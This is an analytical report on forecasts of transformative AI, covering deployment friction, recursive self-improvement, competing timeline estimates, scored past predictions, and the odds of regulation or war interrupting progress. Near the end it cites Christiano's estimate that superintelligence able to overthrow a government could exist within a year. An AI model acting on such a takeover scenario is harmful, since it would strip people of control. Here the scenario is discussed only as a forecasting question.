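New firms can avoid part of this problem by organising around AI from the start. The JPMorganChase Institute found that 6.5% of small businesses founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019. This comparison overstates the newer firms' advantage, because the 2019 firms started before ChatGPT existed. But young firms can't transform an economy quickly while they remain a small part of it. If businesses under eight years old make a fifth of all sales and AI raises their revenue by 7%,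 total sales grow by only 1.4%, and by less if some of the added revenue is taken from older firms.

AI might also do some of the reorganising, such as converting old records, rewriting software or reviewing code written by other AI systems. None of these studies measures how much time this saves. AI can draft a new hospital procedure overnight, but the hospital's managers, staff and insurers still have to agree to it.

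### Could friction slow AI research itself?

Most of these obstacles affect the economic date but not the capability date. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that they would delay capability too. Homeostasis is self-regulation, as when a body sweats to cool down. In Leicht's account, faster AI progress creates more friction in deployment, which slows the development of the next systems in three ways.

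The first effect is strain inside AI companies. A research group that suddenly acquires a mass market needs lawyers, marketers and many more managers, and may lose the culture that made it inventive. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects, and evidence from 2026 offers little support for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had many customers that year, yet pretraining loss seems to have fallen faster at both companies than before. Nobody can observe whether they would have advanced even faster without the strain.

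Competition for chips is a more concrete problem. The supply of chips in a given year depends largely on decisions made years earlier, and a chip that serves customers can't train a new model at the same time. Greater efficiency may not be enough to prevent a shortage. Leicht suggests that prices fall about threefold a year, but if agents work twice as long on each task and people use them twice as often, they need four times as much computation. Most small businesses use AI only lightly, which suggests that much of this demand is still to come.

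Over a longer period, however, revenue from customers also funds research. If a company has 100 chips and the number needed to serve customers rises from 50 to 70, the number left for research falls from 50 to 30. But if the extra revenue lets the company expand to 200 chips and serving customers then takes 130, 70 are left for research. The effect on the capability date depends on whether transformative AI is due before or after the new chips arrive.

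Leicht's third link is public backlash. Weaving was mechanised suddenly, which led to violent uprisings, while farming changed slowly enough for people to move and find other work. Rapid automation by AI could similarly push governments to restrict it. By late 2025, though, AI had not visibly reduced national employment in Denmark. Kapoor and colleagues describe resistance to particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and legal advice. Such resistance affects AI development only if it also cuts off investment, chips or electricity.

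Leicht considers several ways AI could escape this feedback and thinks none is likely. Developers might keep their best systems to themselves, but investors will want to see results in the wider economy before paying for ever larger training runs. AI might help make more chips or guide institutions through the change, which Leicht finds more plausible but probably slow. AI might also speed up AI research directly, but Leicht doubts this because many groups already have skilled engineers and still make no major advances. METR's study of Anthropic has weakened that objection by finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

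Friction also matters when it cancels only part of a speed-up. If AI would double the pace of research but the resulting friction removes a quarter of the gain, research runs at 1.75 times its earlier pace. A goal that was ten years away then takes 5.7 years to reach, compared with five years without friction. Friction did not remove the whole gain in 2026, but Leicht's argument is about a level of use that few firms have reached.

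## Forecasts of transformative AI and what they assume

Anyone who names a date for transformative AI takes a position, openly or not, on whether AI still needs a radical innovation, how fast smaller improvements will accumulate, and whether a law, a war or a financial crash will interrupt the work. In November 2026, people who had studied much the same charts gave dates from 2027 to 2040. They differed mainly over the first two questions. On the third, most of the forecasters with the earliest dates made their forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down.

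### Will current methods suffice?

Sceptics of current methods often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) explains that a panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also asked the wider field for its views. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a memory for particular events.

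The 76% figure doesn't imply a date, because respondents who think scaling will fail would give the same answer to the survey question whether they expect somebody to find the missing idea soon or much later. If that idea takes ten years on average and is equally likely to turn up in any year, it has a 39% chance of arriving within five years. If it takes a hundred years on average, the chance is 5%.

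Respondents also had to decide what "current approaches" covered when the first reasoning models were just appearing. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 19%, or about 90 people, worked for companies. About 114 respondents did not join the majority, so nearly everyone in industry could have disagreed with it. Part of the panel's diagnosis is also dated, because AI agents now finish day-long software tasks that require at least some planning.

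François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, argues that language models have delayed the approach that will succeed them. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by "five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats the remark as a criticism of the industry's excessive focus on language models.

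For Chollet to be right, the number of researchers looking beyond language models has to fall, not just their share of the field. Suppose that finding the next principle takes 1,000 researcher-years. In a field of 1,000 people, 10% of whom are looking for it, the search takes ten years. If a boom triples the size of the field but cuts that share to 2%, the search takes almost 17 years, and the delay of nearly seven years is within Chollet's range. If the share falls only to 5%, the boom shortens the search to less than seven years. Lu and colleagues showed that researchers were crowding into AI, but their data don't show how many of them are looking for a replacement for language models.

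Yann LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at a startup called AMI. These models are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he still considered large language models a dead end in July 2026.

But AI itself might soon find a missing principle. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, moved his expected date for superintelligence from most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If AI research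 is similar enough, AI may match the best human researchers within a couple of years and then make many years of progress in one.

The weak point is that a new AI design is harder to check than a proof, because small experiments can undervalue a design whose advantages, like the transformer's, appear mainly at scale.

### How quickly improvements add up

The AI Futures Project expects present methods, improved by AI, to be enough for transformative AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.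 This second milestone would meet the capability definition of transformative AI, while the first might only lead to it.

Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which credited AI with perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use for AI's contribution. They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

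| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

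The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods use overlapping data, much of it about one company over a short period. The February date is particularly doubtful. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore means discarding at least 96% of all runs. If the model gave the speed-up such a low probability because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

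METR itself would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Near the bottom of that range, much of the reason for the new forecast disappears. However, most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they may give dates that are too late.

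Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, looked at the same evidence and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about the likelihood of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, fast enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence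 for such a long feedback loop is too weak. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that present weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

A small difference in the strength of this feedback can change the date by more than a decade. Suppose that transformative AI needs ten more rounds of improvement, all of the same size, and that the first takes a year. If each round takes 70% as long as the one before, because better AI does the research, all ten take a little over three years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, they take 16 years. So people can agree completely about the size of the steps and still be 13 years apart. (Some of the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo also comes from the target, since full automation is a more demanding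 goal than automated AI research.)

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI becoming superhuman in 2027. The forecasters later explained that this had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic puts it between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

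The group's forecasts have moved a good deal in a year. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported almost no change and said they felt somewhat more confident. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a date that moves by about a year largely because of one report could move back after the next.

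Most other forecasters did worse, nearly always by expecting too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they said would take six months took between six and 18. Some of the results were:

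| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

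The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

These misses aren't independent, because a single acceleration in AI would make all the forecasts too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, including his own. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He got the rate of progress wrong, but nothing in his account suggests that a single enormous step surprised him. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected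 no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they underestimated AI capabilities much more than economic change.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, scored

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of GPT-4, reviews the two men's debate from 2008 to 2013 prediction by prediction and puts Hanson slightly ahead. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had considered promising, and on his view that AI would come before computer emulations of whole brains. It favors Hanson on whether AI designs would converge, whether one project's improvements would help others, and how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had thought computing power much less important than clever algorithms, and had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

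The review leaned towards Hanson's view that progress would come from many small insights rather than a few big ones, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. In later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain in training efficiency, which somewhat weakens the case for that view. But the transformer needed enormous computing power to deliver that gain, which supports Hanson's view that hardware is important.

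Other people could score the debate differently. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that it interpreted Hanson's predictions in a way he would not have accepted. Another said that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its time is up, "it might have been astrology the whole time". Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave a date precise enough to score. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, although they disagreed completely about how.

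Hanson was more specific later, when he told AI Impacts in September 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He had based a 2012 estimate on what AI researchers said about the pace of progress in their own areas. He thought the boom of the 2010s looked like previous ones, in which people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. He distrusted surveys that put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away, because respondents gave a date about twice as distant when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

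It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast conclusively, but it looks far too late. Even Erdil's median for full automation is almost eighty years earlier. Hanson more likely misjudged the remaining distance than the size of the steps. The record of AI capability since 2022 suggests he was right about the steps, since progress sped up greatly while no single model was more than about half a year ahead of trend. But he relied on experienced researchers to estimate the remaining distance, and their forecast for mathematics seems to have been about 28 years too late.

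Another possible source of error is the assumption of a steady pace. Suppose Hanson was right that AI was halfway in 2019, with seventy years of work done and seventy left at the same pace. If the pace then grew by 20% a year, because of more money, more chips and eventually help from AI, researchers would finish the second half in about 14 years, in 2033. Hanson could have been right about the steps and the distance and still have missed the date by more than half a century.

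Paul Christiano, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2021, now expects a far earlier date for transformative AI than Hanson did. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Multiplying the chances of interruption

An accurate estimate of technical progress can still give the wrong date if something stops the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, tried to include this risk. They defined transformative AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and reached a probability of 0.4% by multiplying ten others. Five of these were chances of avoiding an interruption:

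| Interruption | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Economic depression | 95% |

Together these five give 38%, so the other five, which concern technology, cost and production, must multiply to about 1%. The pessimism came almost entirely from these technical steps, since the chance would have been only about 1% even if wars, pandemics and new laws were ruled out.

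A critic in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that the method treats too many things as separately necessary. Suppose five random quantities are each as likely to be above their average as below it. Their sum is above its own average half the time, because high values can offset low ones. Requiring all five to be high would put the chance at 1 in 32. Similarly, unexpectedly efficient software could make up for expensive chips.

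The reply was that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the calculation already allowed for dependence. That is mathematically correct, but it does not answer the critic's point about compensation, because a world where one step fails and something else makes up for it still counts as a failure. Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. Ten factors that multiply to 0.4% average about 58%. If someone who properly imagined the earlier successes would have given 70% for each factor, the product would be 2.8%, seven times as high.

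The interruptions may also depend on one another. A war over Taiwan, for example, might bring a depression and emergency controls on chips. If the five interruptions only ever struck together, the chance of avoiding them all could be as high as 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 38% is correct only if their conditional estimates already account for such links.

Their 62% chance of interruption over the twenty years to 2043 is more useful as a rate, which is about 5% a year if the danger is constant. At that rate, the chance of an interruption is about 9% over two years and about 50% by 2040. Wars and pandemics therefore make little difference to the AI Futures Project's forecast, but they matter to anyone who shares Erdil's median. An interruption would also delay the technology rather than cancel it. A war that stopped AI research for three years would move an arrival in 2028 to 2031,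 still well before the 2043 deadline. Earlier wars showed that the length of the delay depends on what the war destroys.

### Shares, pacing and legislation in late 2026

The fall in technology shares in November 2026 might interrupt progress in AI. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. A fall in share prices delays invention only if companies then buy less computing power. If a crash cut the growth of training computation from 4.5-fold to twofold a year for two years, computation would end up about 13 months behind its previous trend. That would matter little to a forecast for 2027, because companies will do most of next year's research on chips that they already own or have ordered. The effect on the use of AI is less clear, because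 new AI firms might run out of money, but data centres might rent out spare capacity cheaply.

Proposals to slow AI deliberately differ in whether they slow research or only release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Withholding a model delays its use by everyone outside the company. The company's own researchers can still work with the model, so withholding it delays invention only if the lost revenue later cuts into research.

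Christiano's proposal affects invention directly, because he wants the companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods had made training about 2.1 times as efficient each year, while computation grew about 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods supplied a third of the yearly gain, so a one-year pause in methods alone would delay progress by about four months. The delay would be longer now if AI is mainly speeding up the search for methods, as Lifland and colleagues believe. The pause would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can count chips but can't see whether a researcher has had a new idea. Kaplan's suggestion to use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down would at least give the companies something to measure.

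Congress could also slow AI, but none of its main proposals was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, each of which would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would mainly delay use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and its effect would depend mostly on how often the regulator blocked a model and at what stage. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to delaying invention, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects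 AI to take over AI research.
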